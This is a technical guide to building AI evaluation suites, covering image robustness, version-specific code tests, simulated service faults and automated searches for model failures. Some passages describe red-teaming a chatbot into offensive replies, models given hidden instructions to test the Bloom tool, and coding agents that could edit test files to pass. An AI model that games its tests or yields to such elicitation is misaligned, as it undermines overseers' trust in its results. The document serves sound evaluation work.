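ImageNet-C's standard summary, mean corruption error, divides a model's error rate under each kind of damage by a weaker reference model's and averages the results. The score therefore mixes robustness with general ability. In VLM-RobustBench, Qwen3-VL-30B had a mean corruption error of 62.9% on MMBench, with Gemma-3-12B as the reference. But on clean images, Qwen already made 63% as many mistakes as Gemma (9.3% of questions, compared with 14.7%), so the damage hardly changed the ratio.

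Saxena and colleagues add a measure that compares each model with itself. Visual gain is the accuracy that a model owes to the images:

Visual gain = accuracy with clean images − accuracy without images.

Relative corruption error is the share of this gain that the damage removes:

Relative corruption error = (accuracy with clean images − accuracy with damaged images) / visual gain.

At 100%, the damaged image is worth no more to the model than no image at all. The results for Qwen3-VL-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, under the most harmful setting for each question set are very different:

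| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with clean images | 88.4% | 31.5% |
| Accuracy without images | 40.2% | 24.4% |
| Visual gain | 48.2 points | 7.1 points |
| Largest loss | 26.3 points | 7.4 points |
| Relative corruption error | 55% | 104% |

On MMMU-Pro, the model apparently did worse with a distorted image than with none, and the paper calls the two settings with this result "truly adversarial". The numbers are too close to support that. The model got 24.1% of the questions right with the distorted images and 24.4% without images, a difference of less than two questions out of 532. The standard error of each score is about 2 points:

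√(0.24 × 0.76 / 532) ≈ 0.019.

The loss of 7.4 points is also the largest of 133, and choosing the largest of many noisy results tends to exaggerate it. On average, an edit changed 2.4% of this model's answers from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right, which gives a loss measured on 532 questions a standard error of about 1 point. If all 133 edits were harmless and independent, the largest apparent loss would still be about 2.5 points, so such results need a correction for many comparisons. The visual gain is uncertain too. If we treat the scores with and without images as independent, its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 12 points, so a percentage calculated by dividing by it is unstable.

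The model probably loses accuracy on these images, because the same distortions were among the worst for the other models. But its low visual gain means MMMU-Pro is a poor test of how it handles images. Nearly three quarters of the settings raised its score, which suggests that it barely used the images or that its score with clean images happened to be low. A version of the model that reasons before answering scored 43.5% on MMMU-Pro with clean images and lost up to 19.1 points with distorted ones.

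A team can quickly check whether its image tests depend on the images by running each test once without its image. If several models still answer correctly, they can probably infer the answer from the question alone, and the test won't show whether a model can read a damaged picture.

### Covering part of an image

To design an occlusion test, the team starts with the question and finds the part of the image that contains the answer, then decides what to cover. The random masks in VLM-RobustBench cover 5%, 15% or 25% of the picture, regardless of where the relevant object is. A mask over a quarter of a screenshot may miss the error message, while one over 1% may hide the only digit needed to answer the question.

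A better measure of severity is how much of the relevant object remains visible. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, placed objects such as cabinets in front of others in computer-generated rooms, so they could count the pixels exactly:

Visible fraction = target pixels visible with the added object / target pixels visible without it.

They treat the target as fully hidden if this fraction is below 5%. The formula ignores objects that already blocked the target, so a chair that stood half behind a table starts at 100%. For text, even an accurate pixel count is a poor measure. Covering the last digit of the error code 40713 hides only a fifth of the code, but the customer can no longer look it up. The team should record which characters are hidden.

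A black box is an easy way to cover part of an image, but it doesn't look like a chat window or a thumb over the lens, and it makes it obvious that something is missing. To make more natural covers, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Visible*, chose photographs in which an object was fully visible and used an image generator to produce a plausible second object. They pasted it in at ten random sizes and positions and used GPT-4o to pick the most believable version. The original photograph shows what the new object hides, and the new object's outline gives the exact share covered.

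Liu and colleagues made 40,000 pictures this way and kept only 1,365 after checking them by hand. Developers building a screenshot test suite can avoid most of this work by pasting real pop-ups where the product displays them.

The resulting benchmark, O-Bench, includes questions about whether an object is partly covered, what the whole object looks like and how much of it is hidden. Three volunteers scored 89.6% on average. The best of 22 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 62.2%, and guessing would score 35.0%. The gap between people and the best model is 27 points. Few products need to estimate the percentage of an object that is hidden, and without that task the gap is 23 points. On questions about an object's full appearance, the models' average accuracy fell from 57.3% when less than 20% of the object was hidden to 36.8% when at least 40% was.

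These scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the covering, because the models didn't answer the same questions about the uncovered photographs. Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *CAPTURe*, made this comparison with 924 photographs of objects in regular patterns, such as rolls on a tray. They drew a black box over some of the objects and asked models to count all of them, assuming that the pattern continued behind the box. If y is the true number and ŷ the model's answer, the error is

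|y − ŷ| / (y + ŷ).

Answering 16 when there are 20 rolls gives an error of 4/36, or 11%. On 100 of the covered photographs, the average error was 3.8% for people and 14.1% for GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's error on the full set was 13.3% with the uncovered photographs and 14.8% with the covered ones, so most of its error came from poor counting rather than from the box. Adding the box raised the error of the other three models, which also date from 2024, by 6.6 to 10.4 percentage points.

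Pothiraj and colleagues also tested CountGD, a specialised program that counts only visible objects. On photographs that weren't in its training data, its error rose from 3.2% to 10.3% when a box covered part of the pattern, but it still did better than all four vision-language models. It would have ranked first in a suite of only covered images, even though it can't infer what is behind the box.

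### When the evidence is hidden

The pattern in *CAPTURe* lets a model work out how many objects are behind the box. In other images nothing reveals the hidden part, so the team has to set the correct response for each combination of question and cover. A screenshot with a chat window in front of it might need these tests:

| What the window covers | Question | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| A blank margin | What is the error code? | Give the code |
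| Step 3 in a list numbered 1 to 5 | How many steps are there? | Five |
| The last digit of the code | What is the error code? | Give the visible digits and point out that one is hidden |
| The whole message | What is the error code? | Explain that the window covers it |
| The whole message | Can you read the error message? | No |

Zhang and colleagues followed similar rules. For partly hidden objects, they kept only questions that people could reliably answer from what remained visible. For fully hidden objects, the correct answer to questions about size, position or depth was "Cannot determine", but questions about whether the object was visible still had a definite answer. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.0 Flash. As the object disappeared, the models became only slightly and inconsistently more likely to answer "Cannot determine".

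More structured prompts improved the models' scores on the unanswerable questions but reduced their accuracy on the answerable ones. An occlusion slice therefore needs both images that show enough to answer the question and images that don't, just as a slice of ambiguous requests also needs clear ones.

*TRAPSBench* covers the newer commercial models Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, and its tests include 202 ill-posed questions about occlusion. It argues that models fail such questions because they encode a reason to hold back internally but don't express it in their answers. If that is right, the models may have less trouble seeing the obstruction than acting on it.

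*VB* (2026) tests whether models can judge what is visible in an image, and lets them abstain. Of the nine models tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall scores, ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmark has only 100 families of images, so small differences between models could be due to chance. Still, a newer model may not be better at recognising what it can't see.

### Unfamiliar images

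Testers can make damaged and occluded images by altering ordinary pictures, but some slices need pictures with different content. Three older collections for image classifiers show how to find them. ObjectNet (2019) contains photographs of objects from unusual viewpoints and against varied backgrounds. ImageNet-R (2021) contains renditions such as drawings and sculptures. ImageNet-A contains unedited photographs kept because a classifier got them wrong, so it is partly adversarial.

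The support assistant's suite could include a monitor photographed from the side, a hand-drawn sketch of a settings page and a screenshot from a version of the product that few customers still use. Such images usually differ from ordinary ones in several ways at once. A model may fail on the sketch because of its style, or because the customer left out a button. Asking the same question about photos of the same screen taken from the front and from the side isolates the effect of viewpoint.

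Zhang and colleagues could move the camera in their computer-generated rooms without moving anything else. They asked models to compare the height or width of two objects of the same kind, such as two paintings. To measure how misleading a view was, they divided the apparent size of the smaller object by that of the larger one. If a 40 cm painting spans 200 pixels because it hangs near the camera, and a 60 cm painting spans 160, the ratio is 1.25 and the smaller painting looks larger. As this ratio increased, the models relied more on apparent size and made more mistakes.

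A better viewpoint helped the models more than adding depth information to the misleading view. The stronger models could often pick the most informative of five views when told to choose, but they did much worse when they first had to recognise that they needed another view. A support assistant can get another view by asking the customer for another photograph, and a test should accept that request if people can't answer from the first one either.

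### Misleading details

A sharp, complete and familiar image can still contain a detail that misleads a model. For example, a screenshot may show an error message next to a help article about a different error. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) call such a detail a semantic distractor. It must be true, plausible and irrelevant to the question, so that the correct answer stays the same.

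They collected 800 questions with images, mostly about mathematics and other subjects that require reasoning. Annotators added distractors to 100 of the images by hand. GPT-5.5 used these as examples to write editing instructions for the rest, and an image generator carried them out. People then checked every generated image against the requirements, which left 506 questions. These checks guard against distractors that are actually relevant, as some of GSM-Symbolic's may have been.

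| Model | Original image | With distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 85.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% |

Five reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL lost between 8.1 and 12.8 points, while Qwen2.5-VL itself lost 6.3. The reasoning models were about as robust to ordinary damage, such as noise and blur, as the models they came from. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that reasoning can worsen the effect of a distraction, because the model bases further steps on the irrelevant detail.

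All six comparisons point in the same direction, but they aren't fully independent, because five share one base model. An unusually good result for that model would affect all five. In the sixth, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B lost 2.8 points more than the standard version, a difference of about 14 questions. The study also has no control images with a neutral addition, such as a plain border or an unrelated logo. Without them, we can't tell how much of each loss comes from the misleading content and how much from the extra clutter or the image generator.

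The models' explanations don't reliably show which errors the distractor caused. GPT-5 mentioned the distractor in 53.4% of its wrong answers and only 9.1% of its correct ones. Nearly 60 wrong answers mentioned it, but the model's score fell by only about 18 questions. GPT-5 would probably have got many of the others wrong anyway, and a model that is struggling with a question may mention more of what it sees. A team can find the answers that the distractor changed by comparing each distracted test with its original.

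None of these studies covers the strongest models of autumn 2026. The evidence on ordinary image damage is the furthest behind those models, because VLM-RobustBench tested only open-weight models, and Sun and colleagues ran their noise and blur tests only on Qwen models. A team that uses a commercial model can run a pilot with 200 of its customers' images, testing each one clean, left out of the prompt, compressed as the product compresses uploads, and partly covered by a real pop-up. That takes only 800 calls, and comparing the results for each image will show which kind of difficulty needs more tests.

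## Testing rare and version-specific API use in code

When a coding task leaves out a detail the model needs, that detail is often which version of a library the customer has installed.

Models learn APIs, the functions that libraries and online services offer to other programs, largely from code in their training data. That code probably contains many examples of the common calls, few of the unusual ones, and a mixture of versions that contradict one another. Rare use can go wrong in several ways:

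| Fault | Example | What the test checks |
|---|---|---|
| Function absent from the installed version | The script calls a function that the library gained one release later | The script runs in the customer's version |
| Deprecated call that still runs | The old function prints a warning and returns the right result | Which function the script calls, as a separate score |
| Uncommon parameter | The customer wants semicolons between columns, and the script sets the wrong option | The contents of the exported file |
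| Missing error handling | One locked record stops the whole export | The other records are there, and the script reports the locked one |
| Invented package | The script imports a plausible package that nobody has published | Every package is on an approved list |
| Boundary input | The customer list is empty, or contains a null date, a million rows, an Arabic name or times from two time zones | The result for each of these inputs |

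A deprecated function is one that the library's developers advise against using and usually plan to remove. Agents that call online services while they work also face problems such as timeouts and incomplete replies, and testing for these requires a simulated service.

### Building a version-specific test

Changelogs of popular libraries are the best place to start, because they list what each release added, renamed or removed. Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) spent about 350 hours using them to write the 328 Python tasks in *GitChameleon 2.0*, which cover 26 libraries. They skipped changes that don't affect how a program calls the library, such as a more accurate calculation behind the same function.

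One of the tasks from Misra and colleagues asks for a modified Bessel function of order 1, which is common in physics and engineering. The machine-learning library PyTorch now provides it as `torch.special.i1`, but version 1.9.0 does not. The tester should confirm such a change in the library itself, since documentation can be wrong. Misra and colleagues date the whole `torch.special` module to version 1.10 in one table, but their account of a program that failed under 1.9.0 implies the module was already there and only `i1` was missing. *LibEvoBench* (2026) counts a function as present in a version only if the documentation lists it and the installed library contains it.

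The next step is to pin the exact version of everything the program uses. For the Bessel task, that means Python 3.7, PyTorch 1.9.0, SciPy 1.7.3 and NumPy 1.21.6, in a fresh container. The model must be able to find out the versions, either from the prompt or by inspecting the environment. Otherwise the request is underspecified, and the test measures whether the model asks for them.

The tester then writes a task whose correct solution depends on the version. In this example, the model must use PyTorch's special functions if the version has them and another library if not. Under PyTorch 1.9.0, the reference solution converts the data, calls the equivalent SciPy function and converts the result back.

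Each task needs a set of visible tests, which the model may run while it works, as a developer would, and a set of hidden tests, which are the only ones that count towards the score. An agent with access to the files could make a test pass by editing the test file. *TimeMachine-bench* (2026), in which agents move Python projects to newer libraries, prevents this by returning an error whenever an agent tries to change a test file.

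Finally, the tester runs the reference solution, which must pass, and the tempting wrong solutions, which must fail. The obvious wrong solution here calls `torch.special.i1` directly and crashes. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a less obvious one that checked whether `i1` existed and raised an error if it didn't, with a comment that this would never happen in version 1.9.0. That program failed every test, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet used SciPy and passed.

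The wrong solutions can come from a model. To build VersionExec, a set of version-specific tasks, *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) had GPT-5.4 solve each task without documentation, ran the program in an old and a new environment, and dropped the task if the program passed in both. This filter removes tasks that don't depend on the version, but it can also remove good ones. A SciPy solution to the Bessel task works in both versions of PyTorch, so the filter would drop that task if GPT-5.4 wrote one. The remaining tasks are also partly adversarial, because GPT-5.4 failed each of them in at least one environment. Writing a few wrong solutions by hand avoids both problems.

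### Inputs that expose wrong programs

A program can pass its tests and still be wrong if the tests try too few inputs. EvalPlus made this point in 2023 by adding many generated tests to HumanEval, a popular set of short programming tasks. The original tests had missed many subtle bugs, as Ding and Stevens (2026) note in *Stdlib or Third-Party?*

A second Bessel task shows how this happens. It asks for the function of order 0 under PyTorch 1.10, which has it. A coding assistant searched the web, couldn't confirm that the function was available, and wrote its own. For inputs smaller than 15, it added up a series that gives accurate results. For larger inputs, it used the approximation

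I₀(x) ≈ eˣ / √(2πx),

which is 0.9% too low at x = 15 and 0.6% too low at x = 20. The hidden tests allowed an error of about 0.001% and included x = 20, so the program failed. Tests at 0, 1 and 10 would probably have passed it.

The correction published by Misra and colleagues multiplies the approximation by 1 − 1/(8x), but the sign should be a plus, and their version would double the error. Even with the right sign, the error at x = 20 is about 0.02%, roughly 20 times the limit. A team should therefore run its reference solutions rather than trust a formula that looks right.

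Differential testing compares a program's output with that of a trusted library. Ding and Stevens used it to check Python modules written with a language model's help against the libraries they were meant to replace, on ordinary, empty, boundary and malformed inputs. This method would easily catch the Bessel error. If a test draws ten random numbers between −20 and 20, each has a one-in-four chance of falling in the faulty range, so the test would miss the error only about 6% of the time.

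Property-based testing works without a trusted library. The tester states a rule that must hold for every valid input, and a tool generates inputs that might break it. When the tool finds an input that does, it usually looks for a simpler one that also breaks the rule, which makes the fault easier to understand. Whether the test finds a fault depends heavily on the rule. The Bessel function of order 0 gives the same result for x and −x, but so does the faulty program, because it ignores the sign. The function also rises as x increases from 0. The faulty program breaks this rule only at 15, where it switches formulas and its result drops by 0.9%. Random pairs of inputs would almost never reveal the drop, because the two numbers have to lie on either side of 15 and less than 0.01 apart. Comparing neighbors among 4,000 evenly spaced points between 0 and 20 would find it.

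Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of random or corrupted inputs to find crashes and endless loops. It suits scripts that read customers' files, where a damaged spreadsheet or an unusual character can stop the program. It would miss the Bessel error, because the program returns a believable number. The tester also has to decide which failures are acceptable, since a clear error message may be the right response to a corrupted file.

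These three methods generate inputs, while mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is. A tool makes many small changes to a correct program and counts how many of the altered programs, called mutants, fail the tests:

Mutation score = mutants that fail the tests / mutants that behave differently from the original.

Suppose a program gives a discount on orders of 100 euros or more, and a mutant gives it only on orders above 100 euros. Both programs pass tests with orders of 50 and 200 euros, but the mutant fails a test with an order of exactly 100 euros. Now suppose a tool makes 40 mutants, and 27 of them fail the tests. If 4 of the others behave just like the original, they are excluded, and the score is 27/36, or 75%. Each of the remaining 9 mutants points to an input that the suite lacks.

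Mutation testing is stricter than the usual measure, code coverage, which is the share of the code that the tests run. An AI coding agent wrote the hidden tests in *GitChameleon 2.0*, which cover 96.5% of the code. But tests can run a line without catching a mutant in it, as the orders of 50 and 200 euros do with the line that decides on the discount.

### How well models handle library versions

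The best models that Misra and colleagues tested solved about half of the tasks on the first attempt, without documentation or a chance to run the code. Five commercial models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 48.5% and 51.2%. Each score has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so these results don't reliably rank the five models.

GPT-4.1's success rate on the hidden tests rose from 48.5% to 58.5% when it was given relevant pages of documentation, and to 63.4% when it was instead given the error from the visible test and tried again. That second approach raised its success rate on the visible test more, from 49.1% to 76.8%, so at least 13% of its final programs passed the visible test but failed the hidden ones. Before the feedback, the two success rates differed by less than 1 percentage point. A team that lets a model repair its code against a test therefore needs different tests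 to score it.

The test also can't score code by comparing it with the reference solution. After seeing the error messages, GPT-4.1 mini solved 68.0% of the tasks, but only 46.3% of its programs called all the functions in the reference, so more than a fifth of its programs were correct without calling them all. Text comparison can also accept broken code. *Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026) reports that code using functions or constants that don't exist could score nearly 0.96 out of 1 for similarity to the correct version.

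A program that uses a deprecated function may work today and break after the next library upgrade, so tests need two scores. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a lenient score, which accepts any program that passes the tests, and a strict score, which also requires the program to avoid deprecated functions. The researchers asked versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to move 82 programs to different library versions.

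| Model | Lenient | Strict | Passed only with a deprecated call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53 (64.63%) | 35 (42.68%) | 18 |
| With added components for particular library versions | 66 (80.49%) | 41 (50.00%) | 25 |

The added components let the model solve 13 more tasks under lenient scoring but only 6 more under strict scoring. Wu and colleagues say this version controls deprecated calls well in migration, although the gap between its two scores was the widest of the four versions they tested. Strict scoring suits a team that is about to upgrade, but for a customer who has to stay on an old version, the deprecated function may be the only one that works.

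*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) measured how often models choose deprecated functions. Models completed code from open-source projects at points where developers had called either a deprecated function or its replacement. According to *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the models used deprecated functions 25% to 38% of the time across eight Python libraries. Many of those calls still run, so this isn't a failure rate. It also overstates how common such calls are in ordinary code, since every prompt came from a place where one was likely.

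### When documentation contradicts what the model remembers

A model may keep using an old function even when the prompt describes the new one. Ashik and colleagues tested this with 270 library changes made after December 2023 and 11 models whose training data ended before then. They asked the models to write a short program using each new or changed function, and gave them either a brief description of the change or that description plus the full documentation.

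With full documentation, the share of programs that made at least some use of the update rose from 74.64% to 92.87%. Of those programs, the share that ran rose from 42.55% to 66.36%. This second figure leaves out programs that ignored the update, so it makes the models look more successful than they were. Dividing the study's counts by all 2,970 attempts gives lower figures:

| Type of change | Description only | With documentation |
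|---|---|---|
| Deprecated function with a replacement | 31% | 73% |
| Changed function | 35% | 50% |
| New function | 33% | 61% |
| All | 34% | 58% |

Documentation helped least with changed functions. Ashik and colleagues suggest that these changes conflict most with what the model has learned, because the function stays in the same place in the code and only a parameter or the order of the arguments differs. The figure for deprecated functions is high partly because many of the replacements were older than the models and already familiar to them. A suite should therefore include many changed functions. The main version of *NovelAPIBench* (2026) has 1,376 tasks on new functions and only 294 on changed ones.

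The models in this study are old and mostly small. A program that runs without an error may still give the wrong answer. The models couldn't run their code, but when the researchers asked them to reason first and then check their own program, the share of programs using the update that ran rose from 66% to about 74%.

The coding agents of 2026 can read documentation, run a program and respond to the error, so a missing function should cause them less trouble. The clearest results for such agents come from a harder job in *ScarfBench* (2026), which gave five of them 204 tasks moving Java applications from one framework to another. Many of the results compiled, fewer started up, and hardly any behaved correctly. The best pass rate on the behaviour tests was 12% for whole applications and 15% for smaller pieces. These figures are weak evidence of how often an agent gets a single version-specific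 call wrong, but they show that compiling is a poor test of success. Changes that produce no error, such as a function now returning its results in a different order, deserve the most tests.

For customers who maintain software over many releases, the tests should also let mistakes accumulate. *SWE-Chain* (2026) does this by starting each upgrade from the code the agent produced in the previous one.

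### Vulnerable versions and invented names

Sometimes the model chooses the library version itself. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from Stack Overflow and asked them to state the version of every library they used. The researchers then checked these versions against records of publicly known security flaws (CVEs). Depending on the model, 36.70% to 55.70% of the tasks with stated versions included at least one version with a known flaw.

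Most of those flaws were public before the models' training data ended, and the models tended to choose the same risky versions. A known flaw doesn't always endanger the customer, because the program may never use the affected part of the library. But many of the chosen versions also failed to install or didn't work with the code. Between 6.49% and 48.62% of the programs passed the researchers' tests.

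Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, while supplying versions from an outside source greatly reduced the number of flaws. A team can therefore give the model a list of approved versions and test whether it uses only those. If the team instead checks versions against a database of flaws, it should save a dated copy of the database, because new entries would otherwise change the score of an unchanged model.

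Models also invent packages. Ding and Stevens point out that someone can publish a malicious package under a name that models tend to invent. A test that only checks whether a package exists would then accept it, so checking against an approved list is safer here too.

Invented functions are easier to catch without running the code. Tileria and colleagues wrote a program that looks up each function and constant in Android's official list. They tested it on code that two models wrote for 51 tasks that involved replacing old Android functions. It raised no false alarms and found 73% of the cases with invented names for one model and 90% for the other. When GPT-5 mini did the same job, only 50% to 67% of its alarms were correct. The lookup doesn't check whether the code uses a real function correctly, so it should supplement tests that run the code.

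### Simulated service faults

An agent that calls an online service needs tests in which the service misbehaves. Waiting for real faults is slow, and causing them could affect customers, so the team puts a simulator between the agent and the service. The simulator can delay a reply, cut it short or replace it with an error. The team has to decide in advance how the agent should respond:

| Fault | Correct response |
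|---|---|
| A request for data times out | Try again |
| A refund request times out | Check whether the refund went through before trying again |
| The service returns 100 of 240 orders and a link to the next page | Fetch the other pages before giving a total |
| The service reports too many requests | Wait, then continue |
| The service has suspended the account | Stop and tell the user |
| The reply is malformed | Try again, then report the problem without guessing the contents |

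*ReliabilityBench* (2026) records whether a retry can succeed after each fault, which distinguishes a temporary rate limit from a suspended account. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) classifies faults by duration as permanent, transient or intermittent, and bases its mix on incidents from 1,774 software projects. An agent that retries forever will pass every test with a transient fault, so permanent faults are needed to reveal that it never stops.

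The choice of faults strongly affects the score. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), 90% of the simulated faults are timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network failures, which an agent can easily notice. *Bench2Robust* (2026) includes many more silent faults, such as outdated or false data in a normal-looking reply. It disturbs 40% of all calls, and 17% of all calls have a silent fault. This setting is deliberately severe and, according to the paper, is not an estimate of how often real services fail.

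Longer tasks also involve more faults, since even a small failure rate per call adds up over many calls. A lower score on long tasks may therefore reflect the extra faults as well as the agent's difficulty with length. Running the same task with exactly one fault at a chosen step, and again without it, isolates the fault's effect.

A team comparing two agents should give both the same faults at the same steps. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tries to do this with fixed random seeds, which determine where the faults fall. However, each seed also depends on the name of the system being tested, so two systems may still get different faults. Leaving the name out of the seed would fix this.

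The final result doesn't always show whether the agent made an avoidable mistake. *SSCBench* (2026) observes that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though only one gave the agent information that contradicted the fault. Suppose a payment service issues a refund but its confirmation never arrives, and the agent sends a second refund. If the order page already showed the first refund, the agent overlooked it or never checked, but if nothing in the system showed it, the agent could only have stopped and asked a person. The suite should contain both versions, and the simulator should count the refunds, because the agent's closing message may be the same whether the customer received one or two.

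## Searching for inputs that make a model fail

The tests described so far start from a cause of failure the team already suspects, such as a missing detail, a typo or a covered error message. A search can find failures nobody expected, because each round builds on the mistakes the model made in the previous round.

The search loop begins with a seed input, often a real request. The tester writes variations of it, runs the model on them, grades the answers, keeps the failures and writes new variations based on those. People or models can do the writing and the grading.

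### People writing against a live model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid people to search for a model's errors in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. Each writer received a passage and a target label, wrote a claim to match, and immediately saw the model's prediction. If the model was right, the writer tried again. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The writer claimed that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, which follows from the passage, but the model labeled the claim as neither supported nor contradicted.

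At least two other people then checked each apparent error. Over three rounds, the models disagreed with the writer's label on 18.5% of the claims, but the checkers confirmed an error on only 9.5%, so nearly half of the apparent failures were unconfirmed. Any search for failures has this problem, because a model's correct answer looks like a failure when the gold answer is wrong.

After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the collected examples and started again. The confirmed error rate fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second. Two years later, *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) offered the same procedure on a public website, initially for four language tasks. To find out what the failures had in common, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) labelled examples from all three rounds by hand according to the type of inference they required (*ANLIzing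 the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*).

### Models writing the tests

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model instead of people to write 500,000 questions for a chatbot. A classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. At this scale, even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless replies, nearly 5,000 of the 18,444 flags would be wrong.

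When the researchers trained the question-writing model to produce more failures, the share of offensive replies rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible". The training had led the model to exploit one weakness repeatedly. A search for wrong answers can also keep producing variations of the same failure.

Later methods try to prevent this by dividing their effort. ProbeLLM, the method that Huang and colleagues used to group failures, switches between asking questions on new topics and making small changes to earlier questions. It chooses between them based on which has recently produced more failures and which it has tried less. It uses only questions whose answers a program or a web search can help verify.

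*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that searches for ordinary errors in meeting assistants, which answer questions about a transcript. A planning model picks the kinds of question to try, such as who said something or what the group decided. A second model writes the questions and checks that they sound natural and that the transcript answers them. A grading model scores each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and completeness, and a score of 3 or less on either counts as a failure. The grader doesn't see the plan, since information about which weakness a question targets might bias it toward finding that weakness.

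To help the planner choose, the system gives each kind of question a score:

score = f + √(ln N / k),

where f is the share of questions of that kind that failed (near misses count half), k is the number asked so far, and N is the number asked of all kinds. After 100 questions, a kind that has failed 4 times out of 25 scores 0.59, and a kind that has passed all three of its tests scores 1.24. The score therefore favours the kind that the search has barely tested. However, the system also labels a kind "dead" after four tests without a failure, and a kind that fails 10% of the time has a 66% chance of passing four in a row.

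With 200 questions per transcript, the full loop produced failures on 7.1% of its questions, compared with 2.9% when the researchers replaced the planner with random choices. A list of 200 questions that a model wrote all at once produced failures on 4.5%, which is a more useful comparison for most teams. The list took 6 minutes and the loop took 35, so a team can start with a list and add the loop once the list stops producing new failures. Removing the score lowered the loop's rate only to 6.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

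*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Anthropic that starts from a description of a behaviour, such as flattering the user. One model analyses the behaviour and invents scenarios. It then simulates the user and any tools in a conversation with the target model. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and Bloom reports the share of conversations that score at least 7.

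To test Bloom, the researchers gave models ten unusual habits through hidden instructions. Bloom distinguished the altered models from the originals for nine of the habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the original model already showed about as often. The best judge's scores correlated well with human scores on 40 transcripts (0.86). But the results depended on which model ran the conversations. For one habit, growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, the altered and original models differed by only 1 point when GPT-5 ran the conversations, but by about 6 when other models did. A search may therefore find nothing because the wrong model ran the conversations. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom where correctness is objective, such as whether code works, because the judge may not be able to tell.

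### What to do with a failure

A failure from a search is only a lead. Suppose a search finds this message to the support assistant, whose instructions allow a refund within 30 days of the latest renewal:

"Hi, Priya from the Leeds office here. We signed up on 5 January, added two seats and renewed on 5 February. The new dashboard looks great, by the way. It's now 20 February and our budget has been cut. Can we still get a refund?"

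The customer renewed 15 days ago, so the answer is yes, but the assistant refuses.

The tester first runs the message 20 more times and doesn't count the original run, because the search selected it for failing. The assistant gets 8 of the 20 wrong, so its true failure rate on this message is probably between 22% and 61%. If it had failed all 20 times, the rate would probably be above 84%, and one run would usually be enough to check a fix. At a 40% failure rate, one correct answer after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked, because the unfixed assistant also answers correctly about 60% of the time. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 Bloom scenarios five times, the scores also varied most for scenarios whose average scores were near the middle of the range.

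Next, the tester shortens the message, checking after each cut that the correct answer is still yes.

| Version | Wrong answers in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 8 |
| Without the name and office | 9 |
| Also without the seats, dashboard and budget | 7 |
| Also without the sign-up date | 0 |

If the tester ran each version only once, a version that still fails 40% of the time would pass 60% of the time, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the last cut had removed the cause. The tester also reads the wrong answers to check that the shortened message fails for the same reason as the original, which here is that the assistant counts 46 days from the sign-up date.

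The tester can now hypothesize that the assistant often counts from the wrong date when a refund request mentions both sign-up and renewal. But any earlier date might cause the same error. To test both explanations, support staff write 40 new refund requests without trying them on the assistant, and make three versions of each. Every extra date is more than 30 days old, so counting from it would give the wrong answer.

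| Dates in the message, besides today's | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Renewal only | 2 of 40 |
| Renewal and sign-up | 14 of 40 |
| Renewal and an earlier training session | 3 of 40 |

The sign-up date raises the failure rate from 5% to 35%. If we treat the sets as independent, the 95% interval for the increase runs from about 14 to 46 percentage points. The training date makes little difference, which counts against the rival explanation. The team should add all 40 messages with both dates to the suite, including the 26 that the assistant answered correctly, because keeping only the 14 failures would again bias the suite against this assistant.

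Many hypotheses fail this last step. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain why software agents had failed at tasks, then built new tasks with the same suspected cause but different data or file formats. Of the 119 explanations they tested, 94 had at least three new tasks. Among those 94, the error recurred in none of the new tasks for 48 explanations and in at least two-thirds of them for only 20. Some of the 48 may still be real but infrequent faults. With three runs on each of three new tasks, an error that occurs in 10% of runs has a 39% chance of never appearing.

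### Objections to searched tests

A test set built from one model's failures is biased against that model in comparisons with others. In the first round of *Adversarial NLI*, the target model scored 0% because the test set contained only its mistakes, while a different model trained on the same data scored 47.6%. In the third round, this bias reversed a ranking. The target models scored 20.4% and the first-round model scored 28.8%, although the target models did better on an ordinary test (91.0% compared with 86.7%).

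The usual remedy is to search against several models and pool the failures. Khairy and colleagues did this with three OpenAI models, then compared them with two models from other developers that had not been search targets. The published totals match the other figures in the paper only if every failure found on a target counts as a failure for that target. This changes the result for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2:

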